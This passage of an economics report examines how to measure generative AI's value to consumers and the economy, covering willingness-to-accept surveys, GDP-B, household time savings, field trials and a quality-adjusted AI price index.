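The table applies the calculation to answers from an earlier survey. In *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, Collis lists the share of users who kept AI at each of seven slightly different offers. Each strip of area is the gap between two offers times the average share of users who refused them.

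| Offer | Users who kept AI | Area since the previous offer |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 55.9% | $0.78 |
| $3 | 50.6% | $1.07 |
| $7 | 46.5% | $1.94 |
| $20 | 42.1% | $5.76 |
| $55 | 28.4% | $12.34 |
| $150 | 27.5% | $26.55 |
| $400 | 12.2% | $49.63 |

The strips add up to $98, the average that Collis reports. Half of that average comes from the last strip, which depends only on the people who saw the two highest offers. 44 percent of users would have given up AI for a month for $1.

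The wording of the question could also affect the answers. The main text of the 2026 paper has "all AI tools", but the questionnaire in its appendix has "any AI tool". The average respondent used 2.6 products, and someone who took "any" to mean just one of them would accept less compensation for giving it up.

### From a monthly average to a national total

The March curve gives a mean of $124.50 a month. Multiplying by the number of users and by 12 months gives

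$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 = $172.3 billion a year

In July, Axios (2026) put the US economy at $30 trillion, which makes the total about 0.57 percent of GDP. The user count is 56 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64, a rate from surveys by Bick, Blandin and Deming. The count leaves out everyone over 64, so the total is somewhat too low.

| Survey | Median per month | Mean per month | Users | Total per year |
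|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 (pilot, 502 people) | $0.52 | | | |
| July 2025 | $3.39 | $98.00 | 98.78 million | $116.2 billion |
| March 2026 | $11.48 | $124.50 | 115.33 million | $172.3 billion |
| July 2026 | | Slightly lower than in March | More than 122 million | $183 billion |

The last user count is the smallest that would give a total of $183 billion with a mean valuation below $124.50. The total therefore grew between March and July only because more people used AI. Between the two surveys before that, the total rose by $56 billion. Higher valuations account for $31 billion of that increase, more users for $19 billion, and the combination of the two for $5 billion.

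That growth estimate is probably too high, for two reasons. The first is that the 2025 total combines a July survey with a usage rate of 48 percent, which Bick and colleagues measured in February. By August, their figure was 55 percent. Using that rate raises the 2025 total to $133 billion and lowers the increase to March 2026 from 48 to 29 percent. The increase to July 2026, which the Stanford page gives as 58 percent, falls to about 38 percent.

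The second reason concerns the $98 average, which Collis dates to the end of 2024, with a top offer of $400, and the 2026 paper dates to July 2025, with a top offer of $500. The answers in Collis's table imply a median of about $3.40, almost exactly the paper's median for 2025, so both documents probably describe the same survey. If so, the 2025 mean is calculated from offers up to $400 and the 2026 mean from offers up to $500. Extending the earlier curve to $500 could add as much as $12 to the 2025 mean. With the full $12, the average valuation would have risen by about 13 percent, not 27 percent.

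Estimates for 2024 also changed. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Q&A* (2025), published in March, Collis said that generative AI had brought consumers about $50 billion of benefits in 2024. By August, he and Brynjolfsson had put the 2024 figure at $97 billion in a Wall Street Journal article, which Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes. Sex, Drugs and Economics' blog post *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) converts the $97 billion to 0.33 percent of GDP, which was less than its author expected.

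Caoui (2025) instead estimated growth from experiments in which people compared answers from two models they had not chosen. He found that consumer surplus per user rose by 38 to 54 percent between 2024 and 2025, or by $37.40 to $52.90 a month. Both ends of that range imply a starting value of $98 a month, so he seems to have taken the dollar scale from the survey, which would leave only his percentages as separate evidence.

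### How GDP-B turns values into growth

GDP-B is a proposed measure that adds to GDP the benefits people get from new and free goods. Its designers want statisticians to publish it beside GDP, which would remain the measure of production. In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) offer two ways to calculate it.

The simpler one adds the value of the free good to GDP in each year and then removes inflation:

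total income = GDP + yearly value per user × number of users

GDP-B growth = (total income at the end ÷ total income at the start) ÷ change in the GDP deflator

Their example is Facebook, which did not exist in 2003 and had 202 million American users in 2017. The median user valued it at $42.17 a month, or $506 a year, which comes to $102 billion for all users. Adding this to 2017 GDP of $19.39 trillion raises growth over the 14 years from 28.82 to 29.50 percent, or by about 0.05 percentage points a year.

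The other method treats a new good as one that used to be too expensive for anyone to buy. Economists call the price at which nobody would buy something its reservation price. For a good that is new and free,

extra growth = users × (R − v) ÷ [G × (1 + P)]

where R is the reservation price for a year's use and v is the value of a year's use at the end of the period. G is GDP in the starting year, converted to final-year dollars with the consumer price index. P is the change in the GDP deflator divided by the change in consumer prices, which is close to 1. The bottom of the fraction is therefore about twice GDP, and the formula gives the area of a triangle (half of users times R − v) as a share of GDP.

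For Facebook, the researchers put R at about $2,800 in 2017 dollars. The numerator is 202 million × ($2,800 − $506), or about $460 billion, and the denominator is about $30 trillion. Facebook adds 1.5 percentage points over the 14 years, or 0.11 points a year.

The weak point is R, the price at which Facebook would lose all its users, because nobody has observed it. The researchers estimated it at $2,800 by fitting a straight line to the survey answers after dropping the lowest and highest offers. Keeping those offers raises R almost fourfold and Facebook's contribution to 6.8 points. A rule of thumb that sets R at twice the current value gives a contribution of only 0.3 points. The first method avoids this problem because it needs only an estimate of what users would accept today.

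Applying the first method to AI takes one line. If generative AI was worth almost nothing to consumers before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the $172 billion adds 0.57 percent to total income over about three and a third years, or a little under 0.2 points a year. But the Facebook calculation used the median user's value, to keep a few extreme answers from driving the result. With the median for AI, the total is

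$11.48 × 115.33 million × 12 = $15.9 billion

and the addition to growth is less than 0.02 points a year.

Only changes in value add to growth, and GDP missed a lot of the value of free services long before chatbots. In *GDP-B*, slides for a conference on economic measurement, Brynjolfsson (2025) estimates that Americans get $1.29 trillion in benefits a year from ten digital services, including Google Search, YouTube and WhatsApp, about seven times the March estimate for AI.

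Some statisticians object that all consumption in the accounts must be matched by production, and nobody sells the pleasure of scrolling through Facebook. Paul Schreyer, a former director of statistics at the OECD, has suggested that households produce the service themselves, using the free app, their phones and their own time, much as they produce a home-cooked meal. GDP leaves out such household production, but a satellite account, a separate official table, could include it.

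### The mean depends on the highest valuations

The right average depends on the purpose. The median describes a typical user, who would give up AI for a month for the price of a cheap lunch. A national total requires the mean, because a few people who gain a great deal raise the total. The Facebook paper uses the median, which understates total benefits if the high answers are sincere.

For AI, a median of $11.48 and a mean of $124.50 fit a curve with β of about 0.41. On that curve, the 29 percent of users who value AI at more than $100 a month account for over 90 percent of the total value. The curve falls so slowly that the mean keeps growing as the highest price included rises. The researchers stop at $500, their top offer, and the table shows the same curve's results for other stopping points.

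| Highest valuation counted | Mean per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $39 | $53 billion |
| $200 | $65 | $89 billion |
| $500 | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | $202 | $279 billion |

Without a cap, the mean valuation would be infinite. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the $500 cap conservative because 12 percent of people refused even that offer. The cap understates how much those people value the tools, but where it is set affects the total more than a year of growth in AI use does.

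The curve also seems to fit badly at the top, since it implies that about 18 percent would refuse $500, while the observed share is 12 percent. With about 270 people per offer, the margin of error on the observed share is roughly 4 points either way. A steeper curve with the same median that passes through 12 percent gives a mean of about $100 and a total of $138 billion. The paper gives no margin of error for the mean, so readers can't tell how much of the difference between surveys is due to chance.

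Converting the monthly value to a yearly one adds a smaller uncertainty. The researchers think people might demand more than 12 times the monthly payment to give up AI for a year. But when the researchers asked about Facebook, the yearly value was closer to 10 times the monthly one, and using 10 for AI would lower the total to $144 billion.

### Refusing to sell and refusing to pay

People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The blogger stevenc81, in *What AI is actually worth*, cites a 2002 review by Horowitz and McConnell in which the ratio averaged about seven to one. Dividing the mean by seven gives about $18 a month and a total of roughly $25 billion. But nobody has measured the ratio for AI, and an average across very different goods is a poor guide to any one of them.

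Part of the gap between willingness to accept (WTA) and willingness to pay reflects a real difference in what people give up. A student with little money may be unable to pay $50 a month for a chatbot that she would not give up for $50 a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that WTA is the right measure for things people already have, which is reasonable for estimating the loss people would feel if AI disappeared. For comparisons with GDP, willingness to pay is the closer match because GDP is based on prices people actually pay.

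The blogger also asks why about 94 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users don't pay $20 a month if the typical user values it at $124.50. This argument has two mistakes. The typical user values AI at $11.48, and the $20 buys only what the paid version adds to the free one. Somebody could value the free version at $200 a month and still see no reason to upgrade.

Subscription data can be used to check the survey sample. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, used card records covering 174 million American consumers and found that 2.9 percent paid for at least one of the four main AI services in April 2026. Since 56 percent of working-age adults use generative AI, about one user in twenty pays, whereas one in four people in the March survey had a paid subscription.

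The survey counted employer-paid subscriptions and services outside the main four, which explains some of the gap. But *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026), which recruited people through the same online survey platform, Prolific, also found many subscribers. In one of its experiments, 16.1 percent of participants paid for an AI service. People who take online surveys are probably much keener on AI than other Americans.

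Using an outside figure for the number of users, as the researchers do, doesn't fix this, because the survey still determines how much each user values AI. Frequency of use matters most. Regular users' median valuation was $36.90 a month higher than that of infrequent users, after allowing for other differences, so if the survey has too many regular users, the averages are too high. People who answer surveys for less than a dollar may also accept a small payment more readily than others, which may cause a smaller error in the other direction.

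The samples have also produced results that can't all be right. Brynjolfsson's 2025 slides give a median value of $25 a month for ChatGPT alone, from surveys in December 2024 and March 2025. The median for all AI tools together was $0.52 in the December 2024 pilot and $3.39 in the next survey. ChatGPT can't be worth more to a person than all AI tools together, since they include ChatGPT. The large changes in the median may therefore have more to do with the surveys than with AI.

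### What happens when the money is real

The choices in the AI surveys were hypothetical, so respondents lost no money if they turned down $500 and kept their chatbot even if they accepted $10 to give it up. The researchers list this as a limitation, and past studies have mostly found that people overstate how much they value things when their choices have no real consequences.

The Facebook experiment used real money. In 2016 and 2017, researchers offered 2,885 users a choice between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a payment between $1 and $1,000. They carried out the choice of one person in every 200 and checked online whether those who had agreed to quit stayed away. Each offer was fixed before the person answered, so no one could gain by lying. The median payment users required to give up Facebook for the month was $42.17, with a 95 percent confidence interval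 from about $33 to $54, and more than a fifth of users would have refused $1,000.

Brynjolfsson's slides describe a later study, conducted with Facebook's owner, Meta, that surveyed about 40,000 people in 13 countries. One person in 50 had a chance of real payment, and about 400 people gave up their accounts for a total of $20,000. The median valuation was $31 a month, ranging from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway.

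Collis reports that Facebook users' valuations were 3.5 times as high with real money as with hypothetical questions. If the same held for AI, the surveys would understate its value. Nobody has shown that it does, and the ratio could be different for chatbots because quitting Facebook cuts people off from friends who stay. The ratio is more useful for comparing the two products. Dividing Facebook's $42 by 3.5 gives a hypothetical valuation of $12, almost the same as the $11.48 median for AI. The typical user therefore seems to value AI in 2026 about as much as the typical user valued Facebook in 2017, before adjusting for inflation.

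An auction would give more information per person than a yes-or-no offer. *How much is social media worth?* describes auctions in which people bid the payment they would need to stop using Facebook. In a standard second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. An AI version would record exact values above $500 and wouldn't need a fitted curve. Enforcement would be difficult, though. Researchers could see whether someone had logged in to Facebook, but they can't easily tell whether someone has stopped using every chatbot, including those built into search engines and office software.

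### Value that GDP may already include

In the March survey, 48.6 percent of people also used AI for their job, and the question covered all their use, including work. Suppose a freelance translator earns an extra $300 a month because AI lets her take on more work. She would refuse $200 to give it up, and the survey would count the value she places on it as consumer surplus. But her clients' payments are already in GDP, directly or through the price of what they sell, so adding her valuation to GDP would count the same $300 twice.

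Employees on fixed salaries have little reason to put a high value on the extra output AI helps them produce, unless their pay rises with it. Humlum and Vestergaard found no such rise in Denmark. The double counting is therefore probably largest among freelancers and people whose pay depends on results.

People who used AI for work had a median valuation $9.10 a month higher than otherwise similar users. Leaving out everyone who uses AI for work would reduce the $172 billion to less than $89 billion, since these users value AI more than the rest. That would remove too much, because they also use AI at home. Asking users to value personal and work use separately would be an inexpensive way to solve this problem.

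The valuations also leave out harms that fall on others or that users don't notice, such as losing a skill they no longer practise. A high WTA can even be a sign of harm. Cigarettes had a high mean value in Brynjolfsson's wider survey of consumer goods, presumably because some smokers find them very hard to give up.

### How much of the gain sellers keep

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the $172 billion with about $14.2 billion of worldwide consumer revenue from generative AI in 2025, which implies that users gain at least 12 times as much value as sellers earn from them. For 2024, Collis calculated that consumers received about 93 percent of the combined total for consumers and sellers. Both comparisons depend on the disputed mean. With the median, the March total is $15.9 billion, and consumers and sellers gain about equally.

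The researchers see their result as part of a pattern that the economist William Nordhaus found in 2004. He estimated that innovators captured only about 3 percent of the total benefits from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. Competitors copy a new product and its price falls, so most of the benefit goes to buyers.

Egan and colleagues find signs that the same will happen with AI. Providers keep between 20 and 45 percent of their paying customers after a year, a lower rate than for many other subscriptions, and people switch more around the release of major new models. Customers care much more about having AI than about which company supplies it. Egan and colleagues expect consumers to keep a large share of the benefits unless one company's models become much better than the rest.

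Nordhaus's figure is a weaker precedent for the claim that GDP is missing most of AI's value. He measured innovators' profits, whereas the comparison for AI uses revenue, which also has to cover computing and staff. More importantly, he used official productivity data. Consumers in his study gained mostly through lower prices, and the statistics had recorded those gains as higher real output. Nearly all of a technology's benefits can therefore go to consumers and still be fully counted in GDP, as long as people buy it and the price index reflects its falling price.

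## Tracing gains from easier access to knowledge across people and time

A survey that asks people how much money they would accept to give up AI measures only what its users think it is worth to them now. Easier access to answers can also help people who never asked a question, and some of the benefit comes years later. Suppose a woman asks a free chatbot why her heating keeps cutting out, fixes it in ten minutes and shows two neighbours how to fix theirs. The AI company has a record of one conversation. The neighbours would not appear in any survey of AI users, and GDP doesn't change because nobody sold anything.

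Economists call knowledge non-rival because one person can use it without leaving less for others, as when three households use the same repair tip. The Brookings article describes AI models as partly non-rival, because serving another user costs very little once a company has built the model. It adds that the benefits spread through supply chains and groups of users without a sale that statisticians could count.

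### Ten minutes a week

Suppose 100 million people each save ten minutes a week on unpaid tasks at home, such as comparing insurance plans or filling in forms. Over a year that comes to

100 million × 10 minutes × 52 weeks ÷ 60 = 867 million hours

At $20 an hour, this time is worth about $17 billion. It equals a year's work by about 430,000 full-time employees, though each person gains less than nine hours. Because it is household production, it adds nothing to GDP.

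If people spend the time on paid work instead, GDP rises. With an hourly wage of $20 and labour earning 60 percent of the value of output, the extra hours would add about $29 billion a year once employers had bought the equipment needed for the extra work. The gain would appear in total hours worked rather than in labour productivity, because hours increase along with output. Productivity would fall slightly if these jobs produced less per hour than the average job. But few people can get paid for ten spare minutes, so the gain is more likely to reach GDP through freelancers, or through parents who save enough time to take another shift.

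AI use at work can also change how much time people have at home. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that workers who had used generative AI in the previous week spent 3.8 percent less time working, or about an hour and a half of a 40-hour week. About half of them saw almost no change. Jiang and colleagues (2025), however, found that workers in jobs more exposed to generative AI work longer hours and may have less leisure.

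A satellite account for household production might not record the gain either, because such accounts usually multiply hours of unpaid work by a wage. At the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's rate of $12.02 an hour, saving 867 million hours would lower recorded household production by about $10 billion, even though families still had the same meals and filed the same forms. Brookings suggests treating AI at home as household capital and measuring its services directly.

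### What people ask at home

Most requests to consumer chatbots are unrelated to work. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which used automated classification so that no person had to read the messages, reports that the share unrelated to work rose from 53 percent to more than 70 percent in a year. OpenAI later enlarged the monthly sample from 300,000 messages to a million and recalculated the earlier months. In the new series, the share rose from 48.4 percent in July 2024 to 67.8 percent in September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). These figures exclude company accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, so they overstate the personal share of all AI use.

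Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026) reports that practical guidance is the largest topic in the latest data, with 28.1 percent of requests, while programming help accounts for 4.6 percent. About one message in ten involved tutoring in mid-2025, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that was about 250 million tutoring messages daily.

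Google's data look similar. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) sorted about ten million conversations from two weeks in April 2026 into the categories of the American Time Use Survey, in which people report everything they did over one day. Of these conversations, 86.5 percent were unrelated to paid work. Leisure made up 26.4 percent of all conversations, education 20.7 percent and household activities 11 percent.

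Americans use AI for dealing with government more than for any other activity, relative to the time they spend on each. Government services and civic duties made up a share of conversations almost twenty times their share of Americans' time. Nearly half of the conversations on medical, legal, financial and government matters took place outside office hours, when few people could have reached an official or a doctor.

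These records show what people ask about, but not whether the answers help. Google's researchers point out that a finished conversation may not have saved any time, and their data leave out anyone who doesn't use AI.

### How much time AI saves at home

Iscenko and colleagues found no definitive causal data on this, so they calculated what different time savings would be worth. They count 17.8 hours a week of unpaid work per American adult, including cooking, shopping, housework and childcare. At $12.02 an hour, that work is worth about $3 trillion a year nationally. The table compares their scenarios with the example of saving ten minutes a week.

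| Time saved | People counted | Value of an hour | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes a week | 100 million | $20 | $17 billion |
| 10 minutes a week | 100 million | $12.02 | $10 billion |
| 0.5 percent of household work, about 5 minutes a week | All US adults | $12.02 | $15 billion |
| 2 percent, about 21 minutes | All US adults | $12.02 | Just under $60 billion |
| 5 percent, about 53 minutes | All US adults | $12.02 | $149 billion |

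According to the paper's summary, saving 30 minutes a week could be worth about $100 billion, but the same hourly rate and number of adults give about $83 billion. The upper scenarios look optimistic for today's chatbots, which can plan a meal or find a plumber but can't cook or clean. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the value of better decisions, and its hourly rate is several years out of date.

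*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on behaviour, using browsing data from the home computers of more than 200,000 US households from 2021 to 2024. A household may start using ChatGPT because of another change, such as a lost job, that would also alter its browsing. The researchers therefore used each household's 2021 browsing to predict whether it would adopt ChatGPT, and estimated the effect from differences in predicted adoption.

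Adopting ChatGPT multiplied the time people spent on leisure sites by about 4.5 but hardly changed the time they spent on productive tasks, such as job searches and education. In the half-hours when people used ChatGPT, about 80 percent of their browsing was on productive sites. Blank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT made productive browsing 76 to 176 percent more efficient, so the same task would take 43 to 64 percent less time.

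Time on productive sites did not fall, so the browsing records don't directly show any time saved. Total browsing rose about 3.5-fold, so the extra leisure browsing must have replaced activities the researchers couldn't see, such as watching television or using a phone. Their efficiency figure depends on a model of how households divide their time. People browse more when it rains, so the researchers used rainfall to estimate how households split extra browsing time between leisure and productive sites. Using the model, they interpret the different split after ChatGPT's arrival as an efficiency gain.

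The estimates are also very imprecise. The 95 percent interval for leisure browsing runs from about 1.1 times to 18 times its previous level. For productive browsing, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of almost two-thirds to nearly a tripling.

In *LifeVal*, OpenAI researchers Yang, Proehl and colleagues (2026) asked 3,837 Americans for the most they would have paid in 2025 for a perfect digital assistant to help with each of 30 activities, drawn from a list of 148. The answers add up to $1.7 trillion a year, or about $6,400 per adult. That assistant doesn't exist, and adding separate answers ignores people's budgets. Someone who would pay $50 for help with any one activity may not have $7,400 to pay for help with all 148. The total is therefore a poor estimate of what AI is worth today.

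The survey is more useful for showing where time savings understate the benefit. Choosing health insurance or preparing a tax return takes little time over a year, but a mistake can be expensive. Yang and colleagues also cite research showing that paperwork deters people from claiming benefits. If a chatbot helps a family claim a $500 tax credit, the family has $500 more and the government has $500 less. GDP doesn't change until somebody spends the money. The country gains only to the extent that the money does more good for that family than it would have done elsewhere, or that the paperwork takes less effort.

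### Trials in schools, clinics and small businesses

Randomised trials can show whether access to AI improves the results people want, such as exam marks or profits. So far, the findings are mixed.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. During maths practice, some students used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some used a version that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest had only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice marks by 48 percent and the hint version by 127 percent. On a later exam without AI, however, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without AI, and students who had used the hint version scored about the same as those who had practised without AI. Higher marks while using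 AI therefore aren't evidence of better learning.

In Nigeria, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) reported better results in the World Bank's *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*. Secondary-school students used an AI chatbot with teachers' guidance in a six-week after-school programme. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a median student to about the 59th percentile. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of additional teaching.

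*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, some of whom got an AI mentor on WhatsApp while the rest got a standard business guide. Over five months, the mentor had no average effect on revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained about 15 percent, while those who were struggling did about 8 percent worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems. In customer support, by contrast, the weakest workers gained most. A support worker can usually tell quickly whether a suggested reply works, but an owner may need months to find out that advice about a new product was bad.

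The usefulness of medical advice from AI also depends on the person asking. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what was wrong and where to seek help. The AI models alone identified a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 percent of the time, no better than people who used their usual sources. Participants often left out important details or misread the answers. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information.

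Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, where some clinicians had an AI tool that warned them about possible mistakes. Independent doctors judged that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. However, the patients of clinicians with the tool were not significantly more likely to report feeling better. OpenAI took part in the study, so a trial by researchers with no stake in the tool would be valuable.

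### Richer and poorer countries

People in richer countries use AI more. Iscenko and colleagues estimate that use per person is 0.9 percent higher where GDP per person is 1 percent higher. On that pattern, a country with a tenth of another's GDP per person would have about an eighth of the other's AI use per person. The fifth of countries with the lowest adoption account for only 2 percent of the conversations in Google's data. The gap may be narrowing, since Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT use grew faster in lower-income countries.

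Economists value saved time by wages, which makes gains in poor countries look small. If 100 million people who earn $2 an hour each save ten minutes a week, the gain comes to $1.7 billion a year. At $20 an hour, the same time would be worth $17 billion. Saved time is also the wrong measure for someone who had no teacher or doctor to ask before. Education makes up a larger share of AI conversations in developing countries than in the United States, which may reflect this lack of alternatives or a younger population.

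Getting information from AI can be cheap even where internet connections are poor. Iscenko and colleagues describe research in Sierra Leone by Björkegren and colleagues (2025), who found that a web search result can use up to 3,000 times as much data as a chatbot's written answer. They estimated that getting information from AI cost roughly 87 percent less in total than getting it from a web search. Teachers there often rated the AI's answers as helpful, but these ratings don't measure what their pupils learned.

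### Costs to people who never asked

An answer on a public website can help thousands of people. Suppose a programmer takes 20 minutes to answer a question on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, and the answer saves 1,000 readers five minutes each. The readers save about 83 hours in total. If the person with the question asks a chatbot instead, the answer is private, and no one writes the public one.

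Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) estimated that activity on the site fell 25 percent within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and to mathematics forums, since early versions of ChatGPT were bad at mathematics. Blank and colleagues summarise other studies, which found that views of Wikipedia articles fell more when the articles were closer to what a chatbot would produce, and that people who adopted AI searched less often for information but no less often for particular websites.

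If the 1,000 readers can all get an equally good answer from a chatbot, lower traffic does them no harm, and the programmer saves 20 minutes. People without a chatbot do lose, and so does everyone when the chatbot's answer is wrong and nobody has posted a correct one. Future models may also get worse at new topics if people stop writing publicly about them, because these sites supply training data. Nobody has yet added up these losses, or the benefits to people like the neighbours with the broken heating.

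Wrong answers cause losses that are spread just as widely as the gains. In Yang and colleagues' tests of several generations of OpenAI models on everyday tasks, incorrect information or recommendations were the most stable type of failure. Losses would cancel the entire $17 billion gain in the ten-minute example if one user in a hundred lost about $17,000 a year by acting on bad advice, or if one in ten lost about $1,700. Other harms that Brookings lists are lost privacy, cyberattacks and lower incomes for the people whose work trains the models.

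### Learning and research that pay off later

Suppose an AI tutor teaches a 15-year-old enough to raise her pay by 1 percent throughout her career. If she would otherwise earn $50,000 a year, she gains $500 a year for about 40 years, starting ten years from now. At a discount rate of 3 percent, which gives less weight to later payments, the gain is worth about $8,600 today. GDP will include the gain if her employer gets more output from her, but only from the 2030s on, and nobody will be able to separate it from the rest of her pay. If a chatbot instead does her homework and this lowers her later pay by 1 percent, the loss will be the same size, and nobody will be able to identify it either.

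The Turkish trial shows that such losses are possible, but it measured performance on an exam taken soon after practice, not effects over a career. Other evidence is mixed. Yu and colleagues (2024) found that university students' academic writing improved after ChatGPT's release, though this might reflect help from the chatbot more than any improvement in the students. Iscenko and colleagues cite negative results from Stromberg and colleagues (2026) and suggest that cheating, or spending less time thinking, could explain them.

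Gains in schools are also hard to measure because statisticians often measure public services by what they cost. Coyle and Poquiz warn that this could seriously understate the value of AI in the public sector. If a school uses AI to teach its pupils better on the same budget, its recorded output may not change.

Research has similar delays and even wider spillovers, since anyone can use a published result. Papers are easy to count, but their number is a poor measure of new knowledge. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, found that scientists who used the models posted more papers to three large online archives, and that polished writing had become a less reliable sign of good research. More papers could mean faster discovery, or more work for the people who check them. Counting how often later research, patents or medicines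 rely on the papers would be a better test, but those uses can take years to appear.

### What better records could show

The Bureau of Labor Statistics plans to add questions about AI to the American Time Use Survey for two years from January 2027, if the White House budget office approves, according to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026). The survey would ask whether people used AI and for which tasks. For the first time in a federal survey, researchers could compare those answers with a full day's record of each person's activities.

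The survey could detect large time savings but not small ones. It had about 7,700 respondents in 2024, so two years would give roughly 15,400 daily records. If half come from AI users and time spent on household work has a standard deviation of 150 minutes across records, the difference in average time between users and non-users would have a standard error of about 2.4 minutes a day. Researchers could then detect a saving of about 34 minutes a week, but detecting ten minutes a week would take around 175,000 records. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers could give a random group of people a free subscription and training, as long as many of them weren't already using AI.

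Exam results can show whether pupils are learning, if pupils take the exams without AI. Education authorities could introduce an AI tutor in randomly chosen schools first and compare marks a year or two later, including in subjects where pupils didn't use it. Homework marks can't show whether pupils are learning, because they measure the AI's work as well as the pupil's.

Health records are harder to interpret because good advice from a chatbot should send some people to a doctor sooner and keep others at home, so total visits could rise or fall. Fewer visits would lower recorded output whether patients had solved their problems or gone without care they needed. Researchers would learn more from the stage at which doctors diagnose serious illnesses and from emergency admissions that earlier treatment could have prevented.

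Effects on careers will take longest to measure. Governments that hold school and tax records could compare the later earnings of pupils whose schools adopted AI tutors in different years, including pupils who moved away or left education. Pupils who were 15 in 2025 will be 25 in 2035, so the first useful earnings data are about a decade away.

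## Adjusting AI output for falling prices and rising quality

A chatbot that costs $20 a month today does much more than one that cost $20 a month in 2023. GDP at current prices includes the same $20 in both years. Real GDP includes the improvement only if statisticians count the better service as a price cut when they build the price index. Real output then rises even though nobody spends more.

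Computers are the standard example. The US consumer price index for computers fell by about three-quarters between 2005 and 2018, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist. That is the fall in the price of a computer with 2005 features. Most buyers bought much better computers instead of paying three-quarters less. Suppose a shop sold $1 million of computers in each of the two years. Its 2018 sales at 2005 prices are $1 million ÷ 0.25, or $4 million, so its real output quadrupled. Without the quality adjustment, its output would appear unchanged.

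### Matching products and pricing their features

The simplest way to build a price index is to follow identical products from month to month. This works well for sugar, but it fails when improvements come through new products. AI companies charge software developers by the token, a fragment of a word. Suppose one company sells model A for $10 per million tokens all year, and in June another company launches model B, which does the same work for $2. A statistician who follows A from January and B from June finds that neither price changed, so the index stays flat even though a buyer who switched pays 80 percent less.

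The other method, hedonic pricing, puts a price on each feature of a product. Suppose that among last year's computers, eight extra gigabytes of memory added $160 to the price. If a new computer has eight gigabytes more than the one it replaces and costs $40 more, statisticians record a price cut of $120.

BEA already adjusts some AI-related prices for quality, but none of its indexes is specific to AI. For packaged software, it starts from a Bureau of Labor Statistics index and makes its own adjustment. For cloud computing, it has added quality-adjusted prices from the firm 451 Research. Highfill and colleagues expect that BEA would have to rely on private data for AI prices until government agencies collect their own.

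Neither method works for a product with no earlier equivalent. Nobody could buy a phone call from a moving car before mobile service existed, so there is no old price to compare with the new one. Hausman (1999) estimated that leaving out mobile phones made official US inflation for telecommunications too high by about 2.3 percentage points a year. To correct the error, economists need the reservation price, which also made the Facebook estimates so uncertain.

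### A price index for AI

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) builds a price index for AI and uses it to estimate how fast US output of AI is growing. Anton Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, but he did this study in his roles at the Peterson Institute for International Economics and the University of Virginia. Patrick McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada, which published the paper.

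They calculate how many hours AI chips ran, based on projections of the power that AI data centres use, the mix of chips installed and the power each type draws. They multiply those hours by the lowest contract price for renting each type of chip, holding those prices constant over time. This puts spending on AI computing at $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, about 2.4 times as much. The amount of computing grew faster, by a factor of 3.1, because newer chips do more work per dollar.

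A separate estimate based on worldwide chip sales puts spending growth at 291 percent in 2024 and 166 percent in 2025, compared with 145 and 142 percent in the American figures. Korinek and McKelvey consider the two methods consistent after allowing for the difference in coverage, though the 2024 figures match only loosely.

The price index uses data that Demirer and colleagues (2025) collected from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. The data give the minimum price each week in each performance tier. Comparing prices within a tier avoids the problem with models A and B, because B's arrival lowers the minimum price in the tier they share. On this measure, the price per token fell about 97 percent a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens after a year.

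Models have also started to write longer answers, about 2.2 times as long each year on benchmark questions. One answer therefore takes more tokens, and a dollar buys 35 ÷ 2.2, or about 16, times as many answers. The price of an answer falls to a sixteenth of what it was, a drop of 94 percent. Dividing the growth in spending by the price that remains gives the growth in quantity:

2.4 ÷ (1 − 0.94) = 40

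Korinek and McKelvey's unrounded figure is about 39. They note that official statisticians consider a quality-adjusted price fall of 20 to 30 percent a year exceptional, even for products such as computer chips. If quality-adjusted prices fell 25 percent, the same 2.4-fold rise in spending would imply that output grew only 3.2-fold (2.4 ÷ 0.75).

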